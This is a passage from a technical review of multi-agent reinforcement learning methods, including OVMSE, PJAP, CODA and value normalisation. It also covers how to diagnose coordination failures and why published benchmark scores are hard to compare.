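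### Remembering old values and exploring one at a time

*Offline-to-Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning…* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents OVMSE, which keeps the offline critic and is designed to preserve what it has learned. In the paper's tests, other methods' value estimates for the pretrained team's behaviour dropped rapidly once online training began, so agents had to relearn actions they already knew.

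OVMSE keeps a frozen copy of the offline critic. During online training, it compares two estimates for each joint action. One is the frozen value, and the other is the usual online target, r + γ max Q(h′, **a**′), which combines the new reward with the estimated value of the next step. The memory target is whichever is higher:

Q_memory = max(Q_offline(**h**, **a**), r + γ max Q(**h**′, **a**′))

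The critic learns from a weighted mixture of the memory target and the online target, and the weight on memory starts at 1 and falls during training. Suppose the frozen value is 8 and the online target has dropped to 5. With a weight of 0.8 on memory, the critic moves towards 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4, and with a weight of 0.1 it moves towards 5.3. If the online target rises to 10, the memory target is also 10, so the frozen value no longer affects the update. The weakness is that a frozen value that was too high initially also persists until the weight falls.

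OVMSE's other component changes how agents explore. Usually each agent takes a random action with some probability ε. With six agents and ε = 0.3, two or more of them act randomly in 58% of steps, and the team loses its coordination. In OVMSE, the team explores with probability ε, and when it does, only one agent acts randomly while the rest follow their policies. If the agents cannot communicate, each explores with probability ε/6 = 0.05, so two or more act randomly in about 3% of steps.

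Exploring one agent at a time suits strategy fine-tuning, because the team sees how one agent's change works with what the others currently do. It is less suited to changing conventions. A team that plays (A,A) in the three-equilibrium game earns −20 whenever one agent tries something else, so this kind of exploration would only confirm that A is the best response when the other agent plays A.

Zhong and colleagues tested OVMSE on StarCraft, with up to 3 million steps of online training. The table gives the median percentage of battles won across six seeds. All the methods build on QMIX. MACQL continues to penalise unfamiliar actions online, while Switch CQL drops this penalty when online training begins. The last column shows QMIX without any offline training.

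| Map and offline data | OVMSE | Switch CQL | MACQL | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 8, medium-replay | 71.3 | 50.9 | 13.0 | 32.0 |
| 6 against 8, medium | 60.1 | 53.4 | 34.1 | 32.0 |
| 5 against 6, medium-replay | 69.3 | 71.5 | 20.2 | 64.1 |
| 5 against 6, medium | 69.5 | 63.2 | 24.5 | 64.1 |
| 8 against 8, medium-replay | 80.6 | 74.7 | 4.1 | 53.4 |
| 8 against 8, medium | 86.7 | 74.8 | 17.2 | 53.4 |

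OVMSE won most often in five of the six cases. On the hardest map, six against eight, it reached a 40% win rate about 1.5 million steps before the other methods. On that map, removing the memory clearly hurt performance on medium-replay data, and having one agent explore at a time beat ordinary exploration on medium data even without the memory.

OVMSE also worked best when its online training used little or no recorded data. Zhong and colleagues observed that offline knowledge sometimes hindered a team, because a policy fitted closely to its dataset can take many new samples to correct.

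### Exploring together

*Hybrid Offline-Online Multi-Agent Decision Transformers for Wireless Resource Management* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the opposite kind of exploration. Its agents are transmitters that interfere with one another's signals and aim to deliver data packets quickly. Each agent uses a decision transformer, a network that predicts the next action from recent history and a target return. The agents exchange some observations with their neighbours, and each agent's reward depends on its own and its neighbours' queues.

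When one agent decides to explore, it signals its neighbours. They all pick random actions and hold them for several steps, so the team can discover changes that work only if several agents make them. The critic also receives the neighbours' actions as input. To protect the offline policy, the method trains the new critic before it influences the policy, phases in that influence, and keeps the best recorded episodes in the training data. In the first task, online training failed to converge without these measures.

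In that task, 19 transmitters choose their power levels. The teachers that produced the offline data were central planners, one with perfect, up-to-date information and a weaker one with delayed information. In the second task, six transmitters choose where to aim their beams, and the weaker teacher aimed each beam at its own user and ignored interference. The table gives the average packet delay in milliseconds, so lower is better.

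| Task and teacher | Teacher | After offline training | After online training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, strong teacher | 30.5 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| Power, weaker teacher | 44.1 | 44.8 | 37.0 |
| Beams, strong teacher | 17.6 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| Beams, weaker teacher | 76.2 | 82.7 | 49.5 |

The teams that had learned from weaker teachers got worse at first, then overtook their teachers. In the power task, this took about 70 of the 200 practice episodes. Zhang and colleagues found that in almost every step of the beam task, fewer transmitters were active at once than under the teacher's rule. The agents had learned to hold back when this helped their neighbours, which is unusually direct evidence that they adapted to one another.

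The scores for each task come from a single test episode, although every method faced the same one. The beam task also places users where interference is strongest, and Zhang and colleagues note that learned coordination has an advantage mainly in such conditions.

### Is interaction the missing ingredient?

MOMA-PPO's results and the wireless agents that learned to hold back both support Barde and colleagues' view that offline teams fail for lack of interaction. But adding interaction does not help with every learning method, which suggests that teams lack something else as well.

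In the StarCraft experiments, MACQL and Switch CQL share the same kind of offline training and can practise for equally long in the same environment. The main difference is that MACQL's critic keeps penalising unfamiliar actions during online practice, while Switch CQL's does not. On the hardest map with medium-replay data, MACQL wins 13% of games and Switch CQL wins 51%. The penalty discourages the team from trying new actions, so it cannot learn much from online practice. Single agents face the same trade-off. *ANCHOR* (2026) found that keeping this kind of penalty online can lower an agent's final performance, while removing the recorded data can cause an early drop.

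Interaction also cannot always make up for poor records. On the hardest StarCraft map, QMIX won 32% of battles when it learned entirely from practice, less than half of OVMSE's rate with medium-replay data. On the five-against-six map, QMIX won 64%, so offline training added only about five percentage points.

In both wireless tasks, the team that copied a strong teacher had a shorter average delay than the team that copied a weaker teacher and then practised, even though practice did not improve the first team. The delays were 31.8 and 37.0 ms in the power task, and 31.6 and 49.5 ms in the beam task. The strong teachers were central planners that chose every agent's action together, so their records already contained well-coordinated behaviour. Separate agents reproduced most of this coordination in the power task. They reproduced much less in the beam task, where each transmitter received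 information from only two of the five others, and practice did not narrow the gap.

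## Making the training data follow the current policies

Joint practice needs a simulator or access to the real environment. A less demanding approach keeps an ordinary offline algorithm, even one that uses BRUD, and changes only its training data. If the partners' actions in each batch resemble what those partners would do now, an agent that responds to the recorded actions is also responding to behavior close to that of its current team.

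Online training suggests that matching the training data to the current policies can work. In the sign-agreement game, MADDPG took the best route when its replay buffer was small enough to hold only recent actions. An offline learner can't collect recent actions, but it can favour old records whose actions are closest to those of the current policies, as PJAP does, or generate new records, as CODA does.

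### Favouring records that resemble the team

*Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL* introduces PJAP, or proximal joint-action prioritisation. It gives each recorded trajectory τ (a sequence of observations, joint actions and rewards) the priority

ρ(τ) = max( exp(−αd²), ε )

where d is the distance between the recorded actions and those the current policies would take. The constant α sets how quickly the priority falls with distance, and ε is a small floor that keeps distant records in occasional use. Training draws high-priority records more often, and the priorities change as the policies do.

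In an invented example from the sign-agreement game, where the reward is xy, both agents currently play 0.4 and the dataset has three records. The distance is the sum of the two agents' absolute differences, with α = 2 and ε = 0.01.

| Record | Distance | Priority | Share of the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3) | 0.2 | 0.923 | 97% |
| (0.6, −0.8) | 1.4 | 0.020 | 2% |
| (−0.4, −0.6) | 1.8 | 0.010 (the floor) | 1% |

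If the algorithm samples the records equally, agent 1's average is 0.23 and agent 2's is −0.37. Under BRUD, agent 1 therefore lowers its number and agent 2 raises its number, so the reward falls. If the algorithm uses the priorities instead, the averages are 0.49 and 0.27, so both agents raise their numbers and the reward rises.

AlberDICE also reweights records, but it requires a model of how the recorded partners behaved. PJAP requires only a distance, so it is easy to add to an existing algorithm. However, a distance does not correct for how common each action was in the data, so the sampled actions are still biased towards regions with the most records.

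### Which distance, and how narrow?

The example uses the L1 distance, which *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL* chooses because it takes little compute and should pick out a few relevant records from a very large dataset. For longer tasks, PJAP runs the current policies on the recorded observations and averages, over all agents and steps, the L1 distance between the actions they choose and the recorded actions.

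The paper acknowledges three practical difficulties with PJAP. The policies that produced each trajectory are unknown, so the recorded actions must be used in their place. Recomputing every priority at every update would take too long, so PJAP refreshes only some at a time, leaving the rest slightly out of date. A good distance measure is also hard to find when actions have many dimensions.

Averaging the distance over agents can also hide a mismatch in one of them. In a team of ten, suppose nine agents' recorded actions match their current policies exactly and the tenth agent's differ by 1. The average distance is only 0.1, so the trajectory looks close, even though one agent acting differently can ruin a joint strategy.

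The batch also has to be narrow, as Twin Peaks shows. Suppose reweighting works well enough that the sampled partner actions centre on the partner's current number, with a standard deviation of s. If the agents start on the same side of zero, the formula for BRUD's stopping point then gives

x = √(0.375 − s²)

for the positive peak. The agents stop at 0.604 when s is 0.1, close to the optimum of 0.612, but at only 0.354 when s is 0.5. That is worse than the 0.437 they reach with ordinary BRUD on fixed records that have the same spread and centre on the optimum. The wide spread makes both agents cautious, and because the sampled records now follow them, the centre of the data moves towards zero too. A larger α narrows the batch, but it also leaves fewer records to learn from.

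### PJAP's results

The Twin Peaks experiment in *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL* used several datasets, all centred on an optimal joint action but with different amounts of spread. Ordinary MADDPG missed the optimum whenever there was any spread. With PJAP, it found the optimum on every dataset, and the sampled actions stayed closer to the current policies. Since the data already centred on one peak, the experiment tests strategy fine-tuning and provides little evidence about how agents would choose between two peaks.

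The other test used the simulated robot HalfCheetah with two agents. The baseline, MADDPG with CQL's penalty on unfamiliar actions, trained for 500,000 steps with and without PJAP. It trained on two datasets, one of good behaviour and one that mixed good and medium behaviour, with ten seeds each. PJAP again brought the sampled actions closer to the current policies, and the paper concludes that it remedied miscoordination here too.

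The robot experiment is weaker evidence for that conclusion than the game is. As a team training on a mixed dataset improves, it will increasingly resemble the good trajectories, so PJAP will gradually filter out the medium ones. This filtering could help a single controller just as much as two agents, and the experiment did not include a single controller for comparison.

### Generating new records with diffusion

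PJAP can only repeat what is in the dataset. CODA, which Hedman and colleagues first posted in April 2026, uses a diffusion model to generate new trajectories. As in OMSD, the model learns from recorded examples with added noise. To generate a trajectory, it starts from pure noise and gradually removes it. CODA uses diffusion only to supply training data, whereas *MADiff* (2023) uses it to choose the agents' actions.

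Researchers had already used diffusion to enlarge datasets in several ways. The simplest is to train a diffusion model on the recorded data and generate similar data. EAQ steers generation towards trajectories with high returns. *Efficient Multi-Agent Offline Coordination via Diffusion-Based Trajectory Stitching* (Yuan et al., 2025) builds episodes from generated segments, checks that the segments obey the environment's dynamics, and improves the behaviour of agents that do badly in them. This method significantly improved learning from imbalanced datasets.

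More or better data does not solve the coordination failures in the polynomial games. Plain diffusion reproduces the distribution of the original data, so partners' averages and spread stay the same, and these are the only information about partners that BRUD takes from the data.

High-value data appears to solve one game but fails in the other. Suppose generation favours the best joint actions so strongly that every sample in the sign-agreement game is (1,1) or (−1,−1). If 55% are (1,1), both agents' averages are 0.1. The averages have the same sign because the two numbers in each sample do. BRUD then raises both agents' numbers to the limit of 1, and the team earns the full reward.

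In Twin Peaks, perfect records split evenly between the two peaks lead BRUD to (0,0). A 55–45 split hardly helps, because both averages are then 0.061 and BRUD's formula has each agent stop at its partner's average. In the sign-agreement game, the same slight majority leads to full agreement only because the agents keep moving until they hit the limit.

### Steering the generated data towards the current team

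CODA generates data that changes with the policies. Its diffusion model learns joint trajectories, including the states and all the agents' observations, actions and rewards over a fixed number of steps. Because one network models all of this together, it can learn how the agents' actions depend on one another and how events follow over time. It also generates all the steps at once, unlike a simulator that predicts one step at a time and can build up errors.

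Ideally, the model would generate the trajectories that the current team would actually produce. If the dataset covers those trajectories, their distribution follows from that of the records:

p_current(τ) = p_data(τ) × ∏ₜ π_current(**a**ₜ | **o**ₜ) / π_data(**a**ₜ | **o**ₜ)

Here π_data is the behaviour policy. The formula makes a trajectory more common if its joint actions are more likely under the current policies than under π_data. The environment's probabilities cancel out because the environment responds to a joint action the same way regardless of which policy chose it.

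Like OMSD, CODA works with the score, the gradient of the log-probability. Taking the gradient of the formula's logarithm gives the data's score plus the current policy's score minus the behaviour policy's score. The diffusion model supplies the data's score, and the learner can calculate the current policy's directly.

Hedman and colleagues drop the behaviour policy's term. That policy is usually unknown, and even an estimate of it would cause trouble, because its log-probability changes sharply around actions that the recorded agents almost never took. Dropping the term also helps to keep the generated trajectories close to the data. The remaining score is

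∇ log p_data(τ) + λ Σₜ ∇ log π_current(**a**ₜ | **o**ₜ)

where λ sets the strength of the steering and the second gradient applies only to actions. Policy-guided diffusion, an earlier method for single agents, uses the same rule. For a team, the joint policy's log-probability is the sum of the individual ones, so each agent's own policy steers its own actions, while the diffusion model keeps the combination realistic.

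The resulting samples approximately follow what the paper calls the policy-tilted distribution:

p̃(τ) ∝ p_data(τ) × exp( λ Σₜ log π_current(**a**ₜ | **o**ₜ) )

In XOR, suppose the data contains (A,B) and (B,A) equally often, agent 1 currently plays A 80% of the time, and agent 2 plays B 80% of the time. The real team would play (A,B) in 64% of rounds, play (B,A) in 4%, and fail to coordinate in the other 32%. With λ = 1, the tilted distribution contains 94% (A,B), 6% (B,A) and no failures, because the dataset has none.

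The tilted data therefore shows the team as more coordinated than it is. This can help with strategy agreement, because each agent learns from a partner that strongly favours one convention. But the data contains no examples of the mistakes the team still makes, so a critic trained on it has to extrapolate their value.

### How much steering is enough?

BRUD's failure can persist when the steering is weak. In Twin Peaks, suppose both agents' recorded numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. For a policy that always plays μ, Hedman and colleagues take the log-probability of an action a to be −½(a − μ)², plus a constant. The tilted data for that agent then has mean λμ/(λ + 4) and variance 1/(λ + 4).

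With λ = 1, the average moves only a fifth of the way from 0 to the agent's current number. Putting these values into BRUD's formula shows that the team still ends at (0,0). The agents escape only when λ exceeds about 5.3. If both start with positive numbers, they stop at 0.56 when λ is 16 and at 0.61 when it is 100. (These values apply only to this calculation, since CODA rescales the gradient and applies it repeatedly.)

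Too much steering is also harmful. A single step along the policy's gradient changes an action a to

a′ = (1 − λ)a + λμ

If the action is 0.2 and the current policy would play 0.6, a step with λ = 0.5 gives 0.4, which halves the distance. With λ = 1.5, the step overshoots to 0.8 but still halves the distance. With λ = 3, it reaches 1.4 and doubles the distance.

Hedman and colleagues found a similar pattern with two-agent HalfCheetah. They generated batches of 2,048 trajectories, each 20 steps long, and measured how likely the actions were under a chosen current policy. The likelihood was low without steering, rose with λ, and then collapsed. For a well-trained policy, even very weak steering produced a sudden jump, which they tentatively attributed to the narrow range of that policy's actions.

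This experiment confirms that the steering works on actions, but useful training data also needs consequences that match those actions. If the steering changes an action but the generated reward still belongs to the old one, the critic will learn a false value. The diffusion model can correct the reward because it revises the whole trajectory at each noise-removal step, but a likelihood score for actions cannot show whether it does.

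### The training loop and the games

CODA trains its diffusion model once, on the recorded data, and then repeats the following steps:

1. Generate a batch of trajectories, steering them towards the current joint policy.
2. Mix them with recorded trajectories in a chosen proportion.
3. Update the critics and policies on this mixture with an ordinary offline algorithm.
4. After a few rounds of updates, discard the generated batch and make a new one with the updated policies.

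Regenerating the data continuously would keep it closer to the team's current policies but take much longer. In the robot experiments, Hedman and colleagues generated new data every four epochs (rounds of training).

The polynomial games, where each agent's policy is a single number, use another form of steering. The diffusion model takes a description of the joint policy as input and learns to generate data both with and without it. The difference between the two outputs gives the direction to steer. If the description measures how well a trajectory fits the current policy in the same way as before, this method targets the same tilted distribution.

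The experiments compared four versions of MADDPG: one used the recorded data alone, and the others used plain diffusion, high-value diffusion or CODA. The recorded data covered the whole range of joint actions, and the agents started on opposite sides of zero, at −0.64 and 0.65. In the sign-agreement game, CODA reached the optimum, and so did high-value diffusion with the help of the limits on actions. In Twin Peaks, CODA reached a peak, while the other three versions ended at (0,0).

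Since only the data differed, these results are good evidence that outdated partner actions cause the failures, and that a learner can overcome them without new interaction. They are weaker evidence that a diffusion model is necessary, because agents that know the reward function could instead respond to their partners' current actions. CODA would be more useful in larger tasks, where the agents have to rely on a learned critic.

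### Scores on simulated robots

Hedman and colleagues also initially reported scores for such tasks. They trained MADDPG with a cloning penalty on recorded data alone, with added data from plain diffusion, or with added data from CODA. The table gives average returns over 16 seeds, with standard errors. "Best alternative" is the higher of the two averages without CODA.

| Dataset | CODA | Best alternative |
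|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2 agents, Good | 7,208 ± 25 | 7,188 ± 23 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 agents, Replay | 6,925 ± 73 | 6,855 ± 80 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 agents, Medium | 4,530 ± 9 | 4,554 ± 10 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 agents, Poor | 716 ± 197 | 2,714 ± 93 |
| Ant, 4 agents, Replay | 1,876 ± 81 | 1,858 ± 60 |

CODA had the highest average on three datasets, but its leads of 20, 70 and 17 points are all smaller than the standard errors of the differences, which are about 34, 108 and 101 points respectively. It clearly beat the weaker alternative on HalfCheetah's Replay data, where that alternative scored 6,439 ± 135. CODA's λ was also chosen for its performance in each environment, and the alternatives had no such setting, so even these small leads may overstate its advantage.

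Plain diffusion scored slightly higher than CODA on the Medium dataset, by less than two standard errors, and almost four times as high on the Poor dataset. Training on recorded data alone scored −65 ± 107 on Poor, which was worse than CODA, so adding generated data helped, but steering it removed most of the benefit.

The first version of the paper described the robot results as strong. The version in *Reinforcement Learning Journal* (2026) omits the scores and that description, and its abstract claims success only in the polynomial games. The journal version keeps the HalfCheetah steering test but states that the test does not measure how well a team trained on the data performs.

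### Behaviour that the data does not support

PJAP and CODA can bring the training data closer to the current team only where the records contain something similar. In the three-record example, every record more than about 1.5 away from the current joint action gets the floor priority of 0.01. If the team moves beyond this distance from all the records, they all get the same priority, and PJAP becomes BRUD with uniform sampling. As with AlberDICE, large teams are more likely to run short of matching records.

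CODA can generate trajectories that are not in the dataset, but its diffusion model learned what is realistic from that dataset. If the steering is weak, the model pulls new joint behaviour back towards the recorded behaviour, and if it is strong, the model cannot predict the consequences of the resulting actions.

Hedman and colleagues suggested that this limit explains CODA's low score on the Poor dataset. As the team improves, its behaviour increasingly falls outside the range of the poor records, while plain diffusion still provides varied movements to learn from. A feedback loop could also be responsible. Early in training the policies are bad, so steering produces more examples of bad behaviour, and the cloning penalty then encourages the agents to copy them. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

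The same loop can keep a team on a poor convention, because steering makes the agents more consistent with one another by giving them more data on what they already do. In the imbalanced data for the three-equilibrium game, the best joint action, (C,C), makes up 1% of the records. If the current policies match the recorded ones and λ is 1, the share of (C,C) in the tilted data falls to about 0.02%, while the share of (A,A), the worst of the three conventions, rises from 64% to 94%.

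Hedman and colleagues propose combining CODA with a learned simulator, using steered generation near the data and simulated steps to extend its coverage.

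## Telling the two failures apart in experiments

When a team scores badly, its agents may have chosen different conventions, or they may have chosen the same one and carried it out poorly. A critic with wrong value estimates can also produce the same score without any failure of teamwork, so the score alone is not enough to identify the cause. Several tests can narrow it down, but each misses some cases.

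### Mixing conventions on purpose

The most direct test of strategy agreement uses a dataset with known incompatible conventions, such as the two ways of bending the arm that Barde and colleagues combined for Reacher. A low score on the mixture doesn't by itself show a failure to agree, because the team might have done badly on either convention alone. A fuller test, proposed here, trains the same method separately on records of each convention and on an even mixture of the same size. If the scores are 0.95 and 0.93 on the single conventions and 0.50 on the mixture, mixing has lowered the score by about 0.44 from the single-convention average.

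The software accompanying *Putting Data at the Centre of Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Formanek, Beyers and colleagues, 2024) makes this easy to set up. It can combine datasets, cut them to a chosen size and match their distributions of returns.

The test can miss an agreement problem if the agents can see which convention is under way, as they could in Reacher with full observation. It can also indicate an agreement problem where none exists, because a policy that outputs a single Gaussian will average two conventions even if one controller chooses every agent's actions.

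### Putting one controller in charge

Training a single controller on the same data with the same method exposes that second mistake. If the controller also fails on the mixture, disagreement between agents cannot be the whole cause. This test requires matching methods, and the methods differed when MOMA-PPO beat a single controller on Ant.

Even a matched controller has advantages besides the lack of partners, because it sees everything and needs no value decomposition. A game in *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Lee and colleagues, shows how this can mislead. Agent 1 first picks a safe state, where every joint action earns 7, or a risky one with these payoffs:

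| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 1 | 8 |

If all four joint actions are equally common, the closest additive fit gives (B,B) a value of 6.5, so agent 1 chooses the safe state. An additive critic made this mistake in the experiment, while a more flexible one found the value of 8. The agents faced no competing conventions, and the additive values would have led both to play B in the risky state. A controller with a full table of values would still outscore them, and their lower score would look like a coordination failure.

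Adding a shared random signal allows a narrower comparison. In their XOR test of MoSDOT, Lee and colleagues kept the joint teacher model fixed and changed only whether the separate agents received the signal. Because each agent's observations stay the same, an improvement is clearer evidence that the agents had failed to agree on a strategy. A lack of improvement proves little, since the agents may not have learned to use the signal.

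### Counting disagreements

Barde and colleagues' videos show teams with incompatible bends, but not how often this happened. Experimenters could measure the frequency, in a method again proposed here, by putting all the agents' policies in the same situations, labeling the convention each agent follows, and counting how often the labels differ. In Reacher, the sign of the elbow angle gives the direction of the bend. The shoulder usually needs a different angle for each bend, so the shoulder agent's convention can be labeled too.

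The count needs a baseline. If both agents follow each of two conventions half the time and choose independently, their choices differ 50% of the time. A measured rate of 5% would suggest that something links the choices, perhaps a clue in what the agents see.

If the agents always take their most probable action, as in the XOR tests, the count must be over training runs instead of single choices. If half of all runs end in disagreement, an experiment with three seeds has a one in eight chance of missing it, and one with ten seeds has about a one in a thousand chance.

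A joint model's success rate cannot replace the count. Lee and colleagues tested a generative method called Drifting on a landmark task with three agents, and its joint model reached valid landmarks 98.5% of the time. However, each agent's part depended heavily on random noise given to the other agents, which it would not have access to when acting alone. Separate policies trained to copy the joint model were much less accurate.

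Counting works only when someone can tell the conventions apart, which is easy for the bend of an arm but much harder for a four-legged robot's gait.

### Retraining one agent against frozen partners

Measuring calibration requires a different test, also proposed here. Freeze every agent but one, and let that agent practise in the real environment, or an accurate simulator, until it stops improving. Its gain is

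Gᵢ = J(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − J(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

where J is the expected return, πᵢ′ is the retrained policy and π₋ᵢ stands for the frozen partners. The test uses new interaction, so it can diagnose an offline method but cannot be part of one.

In the earlier Twin Peaks example, both agents stopped at 0.437 and earned 0.43. Retraining one agent moved it to 0.619 and raised the reward to 0.49, a gain of 0.06. When the agents stopped at 0.437 and −0.437 instead, retraining one moved it to its partner's side and raised the reward by 1.97. A large gain can therefore come from resolving a disagreement, so the gain measures calibration only in runs where the agents already follow the same convention.

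Even there, the test underestimates the shortfall. The team on the positive peak is missing about 0.135, but one agent recovers less than half of that because its partner remains too cautious. The gain can also be zero in a poor equilibrium, such as (A,A) in the three-equilibrium game.

Some of the gain from retraining with the current partners may have nothing to do with them, if offline training left the agent with poor control of its own movements. Experimenters can check this by retraining a second copy with partners that behave like the recorded ones, then testing both copies with the current team. The first copy's advantage over the second measures the benefit of adapting to the current partners. In the Twin Peaks example, the second copy would stay at 0.437, so the whole gain of 0.06 comes from this adaptation.

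### When the values are at fault

In *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (March 2026), Lee and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to value learning and policy training. Their example is the critic whose estimates grew exponentially on expert data from two-agent Ant. It combines the agents' values through a mixing network, which can amplify errors. If an error in the next step's value carries over to the current one multiplied by 1.05, an error of 1 grows to about 131 after 100 such steps. With a factor of 0.95, it would shrink to about 0.006.

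The inflated values then disrupt the policies, because the size of each policy update comes to depend on the size of the values instead of on which action is better. The paper's remedy, scale-invariant value normalisation, rescales both the critic's estimate Q and its training target y:

Q̂ = (Q − μ)/σ and ŷ = (y − μ)/σ

Here μ is the average estimate in the batch and σ is the average distance from it. The algorithm treats both as constants, so the error to minimise becomes (Q − y)²/σ². This changes the size of the updates but not the critic's target values. With the remedy, the estimates stayed stable and the team's returns were comparable to those in the expert data. Normalising only the policy update slowed the growth of the estimates but did not stop it.

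The paper then compares design choices in 16,384 training runs. The runs cover four tasks (two-agent Ant, three-agent Hopper, six-agent HalfCheetah and a landmark task), with four datasets each and eight seeds per setting. They combine four kinds of critic, three value-learning methods and two policy-training methods. The stabilised mixing network came first or second in 17 of 24 configurations. The choices of critic and policy-training method mattered much more than the choice of value-learning method. Weighted cloning was the safer way to train policies.

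These scores are each combination's best across several settings, so they show what a method can do after tuning with access to the real task. An offline user would have to choose the setting without that access. According to the paper, its tasks also have frequent rewards and fairly weak links between agents, which makes them poorly suited to detecting agreement failures.

Unstable values cannot explain every failure, because BRUD still fails when agents have the exact rewards in the polynomial games of *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL*. In larger tasks, a simple first check is to compare the critic's estimates with the highest possible return. For example, if no step earns more than 1 and γ is 0.99, no true value can exceed 100.

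A poor model of the recorded behaviour can also look like a coordination problem. Qiao and colleagues replaced the diffusion models in OMSD, a method designed for agreement, with simpler ones, keeping the same critic and order of agents. On expert data from the predator task, the score fell from 161.4 to between 49.4 and 68.1, below the 100.2 scored by the starting IQL policy. The way OMSD links the agents had not changed, so it does not explain the drop.

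### What the benchmark datasets contain

Most experiments use StarCraft battles, simple landmark and chasing tasks, or multi-agent MuJoCo, which divides a simulated robot's joints among several agents. OG-MARL is a public collection of datasets for these and other tasks. Formanek and colleagues converted 88 datasets from five sources to its format. Labels in their list such as "good", "medium" and "poor" refer to quality, and none identifies a convention.

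A survey of 13 papers found that most used their own data, typically generated by running an online algorithm, and only three reported how much the returns varied. Even a full plot of the returns would not show which conventions the data contains, because two equally good conventions earn the same return.

Formanek and colleagues also measure coverage as the number of distinct state and joint-action pairs divided by the total number of pairs. They compared two datasets from a battle of five marines against six, whose returns had the same average (12.05) and standard deviation (4.36) and almost identical distributions. But one dataset had a coverage of 0.83 and the other 0.10, and the same algorithm performed significantly differently on them.

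Coverage is useful for detecting repetition, but it does not measure the number of conventions either. A thousand XOR records have a coverage of 0.001 if they all follow one convention and 0.002 if they follow two. With continuous actions, almost every pair is unique, so coverage is close to 1 however many conventions there are.

Qiao and colleagues argue that benchmark datasets mix several joint strategies. For the benchmarks, they show plots of returns and two-dimensional maps of the recorded behaviour, but separate clusters could be different situations or levels of skill. Lee and colleagues' MoSDOT paper describes the landmark task's expert data as concentrated on one coordinated pattern. It describes the medium and random data as more varied, but variety among mediocre or random actions does not mean that the data contains several optimal conventions. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement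 Learning* adds that many datasets come from hand-designed or static policies, with nothing to encourage varied behaviour.

The common benchmarks therefore probably contain mostly one team's habits at various levels of skill, although these sources don't include a direct count. One way to check, proposed here, is to clone two of the teams that produced a dataset and swap some of their members. If both original teams do well and the mixed teams fail, the two teams' conventions are incompatible. This test requires records of which team produced which data, and a small drop in performance could reflect only poor calibration.

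### Why published scores do not give a ranking

*Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues, 2024) examined five prominent papers. Together, the papers used 12 StarCraft maps, but no map appeared in all five. Four papers used five seeds, and the other did not report how many it used.

Papers also use the same name for different algorithms. All five papers compare their method with a multi-agent version of CQL, but they build it differently. When Formanek and colleagues tried two plausible versions, the one based on MADDPG did better with eight marines, and the one based on QMIX did better with five marines against six. Their "IQL" stands for independent Q-learners, a different method from the implicit Q-learning that Barde and colleagues call IQL.

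Even tasks with the same name can differ. Qiao and colleagues report that in two-agent HalfCheetah, each agent receives 6 numbers in the version used for OMAR, 13 in OG-MARL's, 15 in MADiff's and 17 in OMIGA's. OMIGA's 17 numbers are the full state, which could make agreement much easier. The versions also use different releases of the physics simulator.

The methods in the preceding sections differ in all these ways:

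| Method | Larger tasks | Built on | Seeds | Meaning of ± |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOMA-PPO | Reacher, Ant | PPO in a learned simulator | 3 | Standard error |
| AlberDICE | Warehouse, football, StarCraft | OptiDICE | 3 or 5 | Standard error |
| OMSD | Landmark and chasing tasks, robots | IQL critic, diffusion | 5 | Standard deviation |
| MoSDOT | StarCraft, landmark task | Flow matching | 6 | Two standard deviations |
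| CODA, first version | HalfCheetah, Ant | MADDPG with cloning | 16 | Standard error |

The last column alone can mislead because papers report spread in different ways. If a method's scores have a standard deviation of 10, a paper could report ±5.8 (the standard error over three seeds), ±10 (one standard deviation) or ±20 (two standard deviations).

Copying scores from earlier papers adds further errors. For expert data from the landmark task, Qiao and colleagues list OMAR at 114.9 and ICQ at 104.0, while the MoSDOT paper reverses the two scores. The papers also disagree on which method scored 47.9 and which scored 29.3 on medium data. At least one paper must have switched the names.

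Formanek and colleagues also trained simple baselines on 47 datasets from earlier papers, with ten seeds each. The baselines matched or beat the best published score on 35 datasets. This somewhat overstates their strength, because the comparison used the better of two baselines on each dataset and counted statistical ties as matches. Still, both StarCraft baselines train the agents without a centralised critic or value decomposition, so their success suggests that scores on many of these datasets depend more on good imitation and stable learning than on coordination.

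Longer training can also reverse a result. On the map with eight marines, QMIX with CQL was ahead of cloning after 25,000 updates and behind it after 50,000.

Formanek and colleagues recommend ten seeds, a fixed training budget, shared datasets and standard versions of each task, which would make scores much easier to compare. They also recommend testing on a "mixed" dataset, but they mean a mix of good, medium and poor play. A study could therefore follow all their advice without testing whether a team can choose between two equally good conventions.
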